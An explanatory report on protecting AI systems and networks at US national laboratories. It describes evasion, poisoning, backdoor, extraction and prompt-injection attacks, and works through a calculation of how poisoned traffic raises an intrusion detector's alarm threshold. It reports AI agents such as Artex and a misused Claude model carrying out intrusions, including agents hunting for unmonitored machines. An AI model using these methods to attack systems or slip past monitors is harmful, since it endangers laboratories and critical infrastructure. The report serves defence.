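# Defending AI Systems in National Laboratories Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats: Monitoring, Feedback Loops and Vulnerability Testing

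## National laboratories, the AI they run and how it can fail

The United States Department of Energy owns or funds 17 national laboratories, whose research ranges from nuclear weapons and particle physics to power grids and pipelines. The laboratories use artificial intelligence (AI) in much of this work, and some of their models are now deployed, meaning they are in daily use rather than in development or testing. A deployed model can lose accuracy as the world changes. Intruders, some of whom now use AI, can also attack it. Defending the model means detecting both problems, looking for weaknesses before attackers find them, and using what staff learn to repair the system.

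### The laboratories and why intruders want in

Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, look after the US nuclear arsenal under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous arm of the Department of Energy. Ten others belong to the Department's Office of Science and do mostly basic research. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are federally funded research centres, each run by a private contractor that is a university, another nonprofit or an industrial firm, according to the web page of the Department's *Office of Laboratory Policy*. The government itself runs the other one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, according to Bureauify's online guide *DOE National Laboratories*.

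The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces the contractor model to the Second World War, when the Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation behind the atomic bomb, used contractors to recruit leading scientists. Congress kept the model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The model lets the Department replace a contractor without dismantling the laboratory. It also makes the Department responsible for the security of computers that the contractor operates. Several of the Department's offices share authority over that security.

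Senator Mike Lee opened a February 2025 hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), by calling the laboratories "a prime target for espionage". Anna Puglisi, formerly the US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, told the committee that China targets them as a deliberate state strategy to save time and money. She said that China works through scientists, business people and students, while US safeguards are mostly designed to counter professional spies.

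Weapons knowledge is the obvious target, but every laboratory also holds unpublished research, and several develop methods for controlling the power grid, which would interest anyone planning to disrupt it. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that the Department had the world's three fastest supercomputers as of September 2025. These machines can simulate nuclear reactions or ageing materials in detail that few other places can match, so a thief could not easily get their output elsewhere.

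Partnerships with AI companies have added another target. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies this target as unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A rival short of computing power could steal the weights instead of paying to produce them. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on networks with no outside connection, but training pipelines and shared data stores are often less restricted. CSIS argues that someone stealing commercial AI secrets from them might also obtain information closely related to the weapons work.

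Intruders have got in without needing an AI model. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document management software, to breach organisations including the NNSA. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cited an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter, who said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been lost. The same campaign reached Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago. A Department spokesperson said that staff there had identified the attackers quickly and that the impact was minimal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lab Once Key to God Particle Research Hit by SharePoint Hack* (2025).

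### Three kinds of laboratory AI

Predictive models take in measurements and return a number, a category or an alarm. They can forecast electricity demand or flag unusual network traffic. One model in the Department's strategy assesses the condition of natural gas pipelines and offshore platforms so that operators can plan maintenance. Operators can eventually check a model's predictions against what happens, such as actual electricity demand or a pipe leak, although for pipes this may take years.

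Language models are trained on very large bodies of text and can answer questions and write prose or code. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS, and the Department gives its employees Joulix, a suite of AI productivity tools. A summary of a technical report has no single correct form, so its accuracy is much harder to score than a forecast's. Catching errors therefore depends largely on whether the reader checks the answer.

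An agent is a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little human direction at each step. The Department's strategy lists agents for stockpile stewardship, the work of keeping nuclear weapons reliable. The list includes both tools in use and tools still planned, but the Department was already deploying agents across its laboratories by December 2026, according to Darío Gil, its undersecretary for science. *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) cites him in connection with the Genesis Mission, the Department's AI science programme. A person can discard a language model's mistaken text, but an agent may have run the wrong command before anyone reads its log.

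Smith and Ingram (2025), two researchers at Sandia, stress in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that any model is one component in a larger system of sensors, data stores and ordinary software. The harm a wrong output does depends on what uses it, and an attacker who cannot tamper with the model may be able to tamper with something that supplies its inputs.

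### Going wrong without an enemy

Drift is a change after deployment in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that can make the model less accurate. For example, a model might forecast a region's electricity demand from the weather. A heat wave may bring temperatures that never occurred in the training data. The inputs have then drifted, which is a change in P(x), the probability of seeing given inputs x. The relation can also drift if thousands of households install electric heating, because the same cold weather then leads to higher demand. This is a change in P(y|x), the probability of an answer y given inputs x.

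The two changes call for different checks. Staff can detect the heat wave by comparing incoming temperatures with a baseline, the record of normal inputs, outputs or accuracy. Electric heating leaves the temperatures normal, so to detect its effect staff need ground truth, meaning independently established correct answers, which in this case are the metered demand figures.

In *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the National Security Agency's (NSA) technical journal, The Next Wave, staff of the agency's AI Security Center sort threats by what happens to the model, without sharply separating accidents from attacks. "Getting a model to do the wrong thing" covers both hostile inputs and innocent ones unlike anything in training. "Getting a model to learn the wrong thing" covers both sabotage and careless labeling by well-meaning users. This grouping makes sense at the moment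 of failure, when an operator sees only that the answers have got worse, but it is less useful for choosing a repair. A common remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, and if an attacker has tampered with that data, retraining completes the attack.

### Five attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a deployed model gives the wrong answer. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known case from 2013 in which researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a school bus. A person still sees a bus, and the model's answer was "ostrich". With full access to a model, an attacker can compute the noise directly. One standard recipe is

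x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where x is the original image, L measures the model's error, ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises that error, and ε is a step too small for the eye to notice. Without such access, the attacker sends many queries and works out from the answers where the model's decision flips. At a laboratory, an intruder might wear a patterned jacket that leads the perimeter cameras' classifier to label him a deer.

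Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. In the simplest version, the attacker flips labels, marking malicious examples as harmless. Someone with permission to edit a shared materials database could alter a few hundred entries so that a laboratory's model recommends an alloy that cracks.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In Smith and Ingram's example, a model classifies stop signs correctly unless they carry a small yellow square, which makes it classify them as speed limit signs. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data or editing its parameters. A laboratory might download a grid model from a public repository, test it for months with good results, and never give it the one voltage pattern that makes it report a failing substation as healthy. Accuracy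 tests are a poor defence because a well-made backdoor does not reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

An attacker can steal a model or its training data without breaking into the system that holds them. By asking the model many questions and studying the answers, the attacker can build a working copy, test whether a particular record was in the training set, or reconstruct some of the training data. Researchers have recovered recognisable faces from a facial recognition model in this way. A visiting scientist with an ordinary account could similarly extract unpublished measurements from a laboratory model trained on them.

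In a prompt injection attack on a language model or agent, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to summarise a folder of submitted papers, and one paper contains a line in white type with an instruction to send the whole folder to an outside address. An agent with access to email could send the folder, whereas a plain language model could at worst write a misleading summary. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could have leaked data through the documents the assistant consulted, and they advise limiting automation in all agentic systems. The Department is deploying more agents, which is hard to reconcile with that advice.

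It is debatable how much of this a laboratory should expect. Smith and Ingram think that the mathematical attacks in academic papers often fail in real conditions, and that someone who has already broken into the network usually has easier options. An intruder who can edit files can change the model's parameters, slow the system down, or flood its operators with false alarms until they stop checking them, instead of calculating noise for an image.

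Attackers can break in through the model file itself. In early 2024, investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository. The files exploited a common storage format that can run code as soon as someone loads the model. Smith and Ingram recommend checking digital signatures and first opening downloaded models in isolation, both standard software security practices. They argue that laboratories should have these basic checks in place before they study exotic attacks.

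### Loops that repair and loops that reinforce

A feedback loop uses lessons from running a system to change that system. People use the phrase for two quite different things.

In a repairing loop, staff measure how a model performs, diagnose the cause of any failure, fix it, and test again. The Mjölnir testbed at Livermore provides the measuring step. Its users attack a model and score how easily the attacks succeed, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. The retest is the most tempting step to skip, but a fix can make a model worse at something else. For example, a demand model retrained on a record summer may forecast winters worse than before.

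In a reinforcing loop, a model's own outputs become its next training data. For example, an intrusion detector might score each network connection by how unusual it is. Ordinary traffic averages 100, and the alarm sounds at 20 points above the average. Every week the operator recalculates the average from all traffic that raised no alarm. An attacker sends connections that score 19 points above the current average. These raise no alarm, so the operator includes them in the next calculation, which raises both the average and the alarm threshold.

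How far the alarm threshold moves depends on f, the attacker's share of the traffic. The average settles at 100 + 19f/(1−f). An attacker with a tenth of the traffic shifts it by about 2 points, which gains little. With half the traffic, the shift is 19 points, and the alarm sounds at 139 instead of 120. Genuine traffic limits the shift, so a sensible attacker would look for a rarely used kind of connection that carries little genuine traffic.

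The Next Wave tells a fictional story about this mechanism, set at a US military base in 2027. A foreign group obtains a copy of the base's AI intrusion detector but finds no way past it. The group then notices that the vendor routinely retrains the detector, and begins sending harmless but slightly odd traffic. The detector accepts this traffic, and retraining teaches it to treat such traffic as normal. Over the following weeks, the group makes the traffic gradually more harmful. NSA analysts replicate the attack and find a way to identify and remove the poisoned examples before retraining, and the vendor ships a repaired version in time.

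The story is an illustration, not evidence that anyone has done this. The defenders learn of the attack from intelligence on the foreign group rather than from an alarm in the detector. This is plausible, because each week's poisoned traffic had become part of the baseline for the next. A laboratory without an intelligence agency behind it would need a fixed reference, such as an old set of known attacks that it never uses for retraining but runs against every new version of the detector.

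Some reinforcing loops are deliberate. CSIS describes one that is central to US policy for the laboratories, in which AI helps design experiments, supercomputers simulate them, and the results are used to train the next model. A 2025 law calls for "self-improving AI models". This loop is safer than the detector's because the new data come from physics simulations rather than the model's own guesses. But the model still influences which simulations are run. If it wrongly rates a class of materials as unpromising, there will be little new data on that class to correct the error.

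### Three tasks under one name

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems, protecting other systems from attackers who use AI, or using AI as a defensive tool. NIST, the US standards agency, organised the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile guidelines, released in December 2025, around these three tasks. Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the profile, said that every organisation will eventually have to deal with all three.

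Protecting AI systems, defending against attackers who use AI, and using AI for defence call for different work. Checking a downloaded grid model for backdoors protects an AI system, whether or not the attacker uses AI. Patching a document server within hours protects an ordinary system from attackers who may now write exploits faster with AI, and the patch need not contain any AI. Installing a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like is defence with AI, but it also gives the laboratory another model to protect. In the NSA's story, the base bought its detector as a defence, and the attackers targeted the detector's training.

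### Threat models

No laboratory can prepare for every attack on every system, so its staff need a threat model to help them choose. A threat model is a statement of who may attack, what they want, what they can do and what they can reach. For the fictional base, the attackers are an organised foreign group. They want administrator access so they can control the industrial systems that fuel the base's missiles. Such systems are operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The attackers have skill, patience and a copy of the detector to practise on. They can reach only the public side of the firewall, but the detector is trained on whatever it accepts there.

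Writing out the fourth part shows where to intervene. If the vendor retrained only on traffic from a closed network, the group would lose its poisoning route and have to look again for an evasion attack, which it had already failed to find. The same detector inside a laboratory might need a different statement. In *Testimony of Jay Tilden* (2025), the Department's intelligence chief contrasted the three weapons laboratories, which often do classified work under the highest security, with the Office of Science laboratories, which host thousands of researchers from around the world. At one of the open laboratories, the statement may need to cover an attacker who already has a badge and an account.

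AI in attackers' hands mostly changes the third part, what they can do. The NSA's staff worried less about a single hacker with AI outdoing an experienced one than about AI helping large numbers of novices to attack. They made that judgement in 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the single hacker may now be a serious worry too. Either way, AI also changes the first part. The poisoning campaign in the NSA's story took skilled people weeks of careful, tedious work. A laboratory that had left small criminal groups out of its threat model because they could not staff such an effort would have to include them.

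## AI-assisted break-ins at US government agencies

US officials believe that hackers tied to China used an AI hacking tool called Artex to help them break into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture in November 2026. The New York Times reported the officials' account on 4 December without naming them, and *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) summarises it. The CIA, like a weapons laboratory, keeps its most valuable secrets on closed networks, but it also runs ordinary systems that connect to the internet, and the intruders got into one of these.

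### What the intruders reached

The CIA system searches public and commercial material for intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, uses it too. According to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026), some unclassified information leaked, but a CIA official said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. A source told Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, that "no other systems are currently at risk". The Jerusalem Post, however, ran a Reuters story, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, under a headline about "classified" systems, though the story called them only "sensitive". An unclassified search tool can still be worth breaking into, because a record of what analysts look up would show what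 interests them.

The attack on the FBI targeted the National Crime Information Center, a database that federal, state and local police use to share outstanding warrants and other records. It took place on Thursday 19 November, according to sources cited in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026). The FBI did not respond to Greig's questions. *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, called the incident an "apparent hack". President Trump said he had been briefed and that "it's not good".

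Hackers got into a Department of Agriculture system that handles payments to farmers, according to an NBC report cited in Xinhua's *FBI investigating cyberattack on crime database* (2026).

*China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026), from the small outlet YAC News, distinguishes the three cases by what each agency has confirmed. ODNI confirmed an intrusion into the intelligence system. The Department of Agriculture confirmed that a cyber threat had forced its payment applications offline. The FBI had made no public statement about its database. The claims that Artex was used and that the hackers were linked to China come from the unnamed officials, who did not know how significant the breaches were. Reuters could not independently verify the Times report.

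No one has shown that the other failures that month were connected to Artex. Microsoft 365 went down, the aviation authority halted flights nationwide for hours, and several large banks had problems. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) noted that the first of these began just as the FBI was publishing a warning about Artex, but found no evidence connecting them. US intelligence officials blamed maintenance and technical changes for the disruptions to air travel, banking and national security systems.

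### The case for Chinese involvement

According to YAC News, the officials cited the use of Artex, other forensic details and the choice of targets. The use of Artex is weak evidence by itself because anyone can download the tool, and of the six groups Microsoft has seen using it, two work for the Chinese state, two are North Korean and two are criminal. The other forensic details could be much stronger evidence, but the officials did not publish them. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, studied a server that the hackers seemed to be renting and found that activity on it matched working hours in China. This suggests the hackers were working from China, though a patient impostor could keep the same hours.

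Officials and researchers also told the Times that it was unusual for Chinese operators to succeed at so many break-ins at once. This may reflect what AI has changed, or it could equally be a reason to doubt that one group did all three. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said that when a new tool appears, China's security services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy it". The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation as a smear.

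Official accounts of this kind sometimes change. In August 2026 the Justice Department corrected an announcement about a hacking contractor in Nanjing to say that the contractor's tools had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve but had not breached them. Attribution matters less to a laboratory than to diplomats, because if six known groups use the same tool, the laboratory has to withstand it regardless of who was behind the November intrusions.

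### How Artex works

In July 2026 a Chinese developer released Artex, open-source software for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, says criminal and other hostile use had begun by August. The developer withdrew the code in October, but others had already copied and modified it. In early November researchers counted more than 1,600 Artex control consoles visible on the internet.

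Artex is a harness, the software around an AI model that gives it tools and a plan of work. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compared the model to a car's engine and the harness to the body and wheels. Artex has no model of its own, so the operator connects an outside one and describes a goal in ordinary language. The model turns the goal into commands, and several specialised agents carry them out with little further work from the operator.

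The FBI's alert describes what the agents have done at each stage. They start by listing the victim's internet-facing systems and testing what any stolen login permits, with checks that take less than a second each. They get in through a known flaw the victim has not patched, a weak administrator password, a password left in a web page's code, or a trusted supplier's login. Once inside, they install remote-control software or create their own accounts, and look for ways to gain administrator privileges.

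In one part of the FBI's record, agents catalogued more than 110,000 entries in a victim's directory of accounts and machines. They also listed which Windows computers lacked CrowdStrike's monitoring software, presumably so they could work unmonitored. When agents tried to spread to the servers that control logins, security software on those servers blocked them. This is useful to defenders because the blocked methods were all familiar.

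Meyers also said, more generally, that the tools had not created new kinds of flaw and that "we know how to defend against this stuff". The tools do what a human intruder would do, but faster and against more targets. The FBI said some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

Attackers who use Artex give up stealth and depth for speed, according to Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, a US company that builds offensive cyber tools (quoted by Constantin). A human spy might spend months inside a network without triggering an alarm, whereas Artex sends bursts of traffic that a monitoring system should notice. Some attackers do not remove the tool's name from their requests. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December, lists "artex-auth-pentest" among the labels that Artex's requests have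 carried. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) A filter for the tool's name would catch careless attackers, but others could avoid it by editing one line of code.

### From one company's model to any model

In an earlier case, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

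Anthropic could see this campaign because the attackers were using its service. It banned the accounts, notified the authorities and improved its detection, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Artex makes that response much less effective because an operator whose account is closed can connect a different model. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common in attackers' installations, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, which is cheap and showed no visible guardrails when the operator described the work as penetration testing. Attackers can also run an open model on their own computers, where no company would see the requests.

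Google reported the same change during 2026. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale application". The November edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026), included an intrusion in the US aerospace sector in which hackers used an AI hacking tool, according to DiMolfetta's *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (2026). Aerospace companies, like the laboratories, hold engineering data that is valuable to a foreign military, not all of it classified. Chinese and North Korean hackers were also using AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks.

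The same Google report described what it called the first fully automated cyberattack, which Russian-speaking hackers ran with a system named exploit_agent. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, adds that such tools leave noisy traces even when they succeed without human help. That agrees with Lin's view of Artex. Such tools may not stay noisy, since a patient attacker could presumably instruct an agent to work slowly.

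In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner gave a more alarming account of a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model broke into classified systems. Some experts thought the threat was overstated. The significance of such a test depends on where the model started. A model placed inside a classified network with an ordinary user's login faces a much easier problem than an outsider, who must first cross the gap between that network and the internet. Even if the model started inside, the test would matter to a weapons laboratory, because staff who rely on the gap may have been slower to fix weaknesses behind it, and an insider or an infected memory stick could carry an AI agent across.

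### Has this happened at a national laboratory?

The officials who spoke to the Times named no national laboratory among the victims. The FBI's November alert lists government, defence and energy among the sectors that Artex users have attacked. A laboratory could belong to any of these, but the list names none, so these sources provide no public case of an AI-assisted breach of a national laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because the FBI had not publicly acknowledged the breach of its own database two weeks after reporters learned of it, and a laboratory might be just as reluctant. Victims also cannot always tell whether a person or an agent sent the commands in their logs.

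The SharePoint campaign of July 2025 breached Fermilab, a national laboratory, as well as the NNSA. Microsoft blamed Chinese hackers for exploiting flaws in the software, and neither Microsoft nor the Department of Energy reported that the hackers had used AI.

The two episodes call for different defences. The SharePoint attackers exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had not yet issued a working patch, so even a diligent administrator could have been caught, and a laboratory needed to notice the intrusion quickly, as Fermilab's staff reportedly did. Artex typically tries many exploits for known flaws that the victim has not fixed, so prompt patching and strong passwords can keep many of its attacks out. Attackers can combine the two approaches by giving an agent a new flaw and a long list of targets.

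### Who can attack, and how many targets they can try

The threat model in the NSA's story began with an organised foreign group. After Artex, a laboratory has to consider a much wider range of attackers. The FBI reports that the tool lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, and Meyers said that "now you only need the intent to be successful". The evidence is weaker than these statements suggest, because the six groups that Microsoft identified are state units and established gangs that were already skilled. Novices may be using Artex without having been traced, but the only change documented so far is that capable groups can do more.

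The attackers' aims also become more varied. One campaign described in the FBI's alert targeted South Korean financial institutions for money and took the personal information of about 67,000 people. A gang like that has no interest in reactor physics, but its agents might still find a weak laboratory website while scanning thousands of addresses. The gang could then demand a ransom or sell the access to a foreign intelligence service. A laboratory can therefore no longer leave a group out of its threat model just because the group would not choose to target the laboratory.

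The number of targets matters even if the AI is no better than a person at each attempt. Suppose that a laboratory has 200 internet-facing systems, and that an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of getting into any one of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ᴺ

A human intruder with time to try only the five most promising systems has about a 10 per cent chance of success, while an agent that tries all 200 has about a 98 per cent chance. These figures assume that the systems are independent. In practice, one administrator may have secured many of them in the same way, so the agent's true chance could be well below 98 per cent. Neglected systems still matter a great deal because an agent can try them all. The laboratory may concentrate its public image and best security staff on its main website, but the agent will just as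 readily attack a forgotten registration page for a 2019 conference.

The FBI's alert describes this preference. Artex does well against supplier portals, old services, employee applications and other systems that receive little attention. The open laboratories have many such systems because thousands of visiting researchers need to apply for instrument time, upload data and collect results.

Compromising a supplier gives attackers still more targets. One group compromised ConnectWise's cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems, according to the copy of the FBI alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The FBI's own document uses the stronger phrase "enabled access", so it is safer to count these as attempts. Either way, one break-in gave the group more than two thousand further targets, all with reason to trust the source of the connection.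 A laboratory's threat model should therefore include the companies that can log in to its network and the other laboratories with which it shares accounts.

### How fast: the exposure window

When a software vendor publishes a patch, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong and write an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of the flaw. Suppose that a laboratory installs patches 14 days after their release. If attackers need 5 days to produce a working exploit, the laboratory is exposed for 9 days. If AI lets them do it in an hour, the laboratory is exposed for 13 days and 23 hours. In general,

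exposure = max(0, P − X)

where P is the time until the site installs the patch and X is the time until attackers have an exploit, both counted from the patch's release.

The attackers in this example have become 120 times faster, but the exposure has grown by only 55 per cent. Once they can make an exploit in an hour, making it in a minute would gain them almost nothing, and the length of the exposure depends nearly entirely on how quickly the laboratory patches. Under these assumptions, a site that patches in 5 days used to have no exposure and now has almost 5 days, so faster patching is one obvious response. However, laboratories cannot quickly patch some machines, such as a supercomputer in the middle of a long calculation or the controllers that run physical equipment.

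If a new serious flaw appears every 14 days, the slow attackers have an open flaw to use on 9 of those days, or 64 per cent of the time, and the fast attackers have one more than 99 per cent of the time. AI can also help people find flaws, which would shorten the interval between patches. In CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, a senior FBI official said that flaws were being found so quickly that organisations already had to patch more often.

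The SharePoint case fits the same formula with a negative X. If attackers begin two days before a patch exists and the site takes 14 days to install it, the exposure is 16 days. A late patch also doesn't remove attackers who are already in. Artex agents create new accounts and attach new credentials to existing applications, and both keep working after the flaw is patched.

Defenders also have limited time to respond once attackers are inside. If agents break in at 1 a.m. and gain administrator privileges before 4, an analyst who arrives at 8 is too late to stop them, even if the noisy traffic set off an alarm within minutes. The FBI therefore recommends that organisations configure their systems to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and let staff review the decision afterwards. An automatic response will sometimes cut off an innocent researcher, so the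 laboratory has to decide which machines it can risk isolating by mistake.

This part of the threat model should also cover the laboratory's own AI systems. Training and data-processing jobs commonly run under machine accounts whose passwords or tokens last for months. The FBI warns that attackers are taking over such accounts because the accounts' activity blends into normal operations. An intruder with the right token could alter a model's training data without planting any malware. The FBI advises replacing these credentials with short-lived ones that permit only a specific task.

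It also warns about prompt injection and recommends that any internal AI tool that reads untrusted material be unable to change records or system settings without a person's approval. An agent that could do so would let an outside attacker make those changes without breaking in.

### Which stolen data can be exploited

Hackers who stole a large archive used to struggle to read it all. One analyst reading 300 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need about 133 years to read ten million pages. An intelligence agency would therefore assign many analysts, search for keywords and ignore most of the material. A language model can quickly read all of it and pick out the pages relevant to a question. Google found that Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI to analyse what they steal, which suggests that this is already happening, although the finding does not establish how good the analysis is.

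This makes a laboratory's routine documents more valuable to attackers. Purchase orders, visitor lists, maintenance schedules and draft papers may each be harmless, but together they could reveal which alloy a weapons programme is testing or when a facility will be short of staff. Laboratories that decide how to protect each file in isolation will miss this risk.

AI has now cast doubt on some of the encryption that protects stolen data. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future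 quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

Three days earlier the NSA had warned that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, but it and other US officials said in a joint statement that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread, according to The Jerusalem Post. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard. A laboratory cannot tell which of its files are at risk without knowing which algorithms are affected.

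Data with a long secrecy life are the main concern. An intruder can copy encrypted files today, or record encrypted traffic, and keep them until a way to decrypt them turns up. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Data are at risk if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the owner needs to replace the weak encryption, and z is the number of years until an attacker can break it.

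A laboratory might need 3 years to switch to new encryption and face an attacker who will break the old encryption in 10. An unpublished paper that will appear in a year is safe, because 1 + 3 is less than 10. A weapons design that must stay secret for 40 years is at risk, because the last copy sent under the old encryption, in year 3, needs protection until year 43, and the attacker can read it in year 10.

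The December announcements reduce z by an amount that only a few organisations can estimate. The laboratory controls only y, and even an immediate switch would not protect what intruders have already copied. It can at least switch its longest-lived secrets first. It should also review past breaches that it dismissed because the stolen files were encrypted, and check how long those files needed to stay secret.

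## AI-written scripts aimed at industrial controllers

Some intruders want to interfere with machinery rather than steal data. On 19 August 2026 five US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against the Siemens S7 series, small industrial computers that control equipment such as pumps and valves. The NSA, the FBI, the Department of Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), that this was "not a theoretical risk". Michael Garcia, a former senior CISA official, said it was the first CISA advisory he had seen about hackers using AI scripts against operational technology, according to Starks (2026), in *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*.

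### What a programmable logic controller does

A programmable logic controller (PLC) repeats a short cycle, often many times a second. It reads its sensors, runs a stored program on the readings, and switches equipment on or off. A PLC that fills a 10,000-litre tank, for example, might start a pump when the level falls below 4,000 litres and stop it at 9,000. Engineers often write PLC programs in ladder logic, a graphical language that looks like the wiring diagrams of the electrical relays that PLCs replaced. Operators follow the level on a control room screen and may rarely see the tank itself.

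An attacker who can change the program could raise the stopping level to 12,000 litres, which is more than the tank holds. If the pump adds 100 litres a minute, the tank overflows ten minutes after the pump should have stopped. If the attacker also makes the screen show a steady 8,000 litres, the operators have no reason to step in. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security-testing company Frenos, says the danger is "loss of view, loss of control" rather than a data breach. If an attack destroys a pump, the laboratory has to buy and install a new one, whereas it can restore a deleted file from a backup.

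Attackers have already tampered with real controllers in this way. At one US site, they loaded a PLC with a program that kept its ordinary functions but overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the same five agencies, the Treasury and US Cyber Command. Their changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone in the control room knowing. The campaign began by March 2026, and some victims suffered disruption and lost money.

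PLCs are also harder to secure than office computers. Plants keep them for decades, and two of the product lines on the agencies' August list, the S7-300 and S7-400, date from the 1990s. Designers then expected only a plant's own engineers to reach a controller, so many older models barely check who is sending commands. They may also keep few records of who connected or what changed, which makes incidents harder to investigate. Installing a patch often means stopping whatever the controller runs, so engineers wait for a planned shutdown that may be months away.

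### What the hackers did

The agencies listed six sectors as the main targets: critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. They warned that hackers could also target defence manufacturers, which use the same controllers.

The hackers searched internet scanning services for controllers that were reachable online and had outdated software or weak protection. Some still had their default login settings. The hackers used AI-generated scripts, disguised as engineers' monitoring tools, to connect to the controllers and read and write data in their memory. The agencies thought the hackers were probably studying their targets and refining their methods so they could cause disruption later.

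The agencies reported no physical damage, but warned that injuries, broken equipment and long stoppages were possible. They did not say how many victims there were or who the hackers were. The August advisory does not mention Iran, and hackers of any nationality can search for exposed controllers. Iran is still an obvious suspect. In late July a cyberattack affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*, and the government blamed Iran for the wider campaign against water utilities.

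The agencies also did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. In other cases, investigators have recovered the attackers' material. Gambit Security found a large collection of such material from break-ins at Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 items from the collection, mostly malicious scripts written by AI, and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

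Investigators can also look for mistakes typical of language models. Dragos's *ZionSiphon* describes malware of the same name, intended to disrupt Israeli desalination plants, that searched for programs and folders that do not exist. Dragos concluded that a language model had probably guessed their names. *ZionSiphon* by Nozomi Networks, another industrial security company, also treats the invented folders as a sign of AI authorship. This method will catch fewer scripts as models improve and invent fewer details. The agencies may have had intelligence they could not publish, but without it outsiders cannot verify AI's role.

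### What the agencies advised

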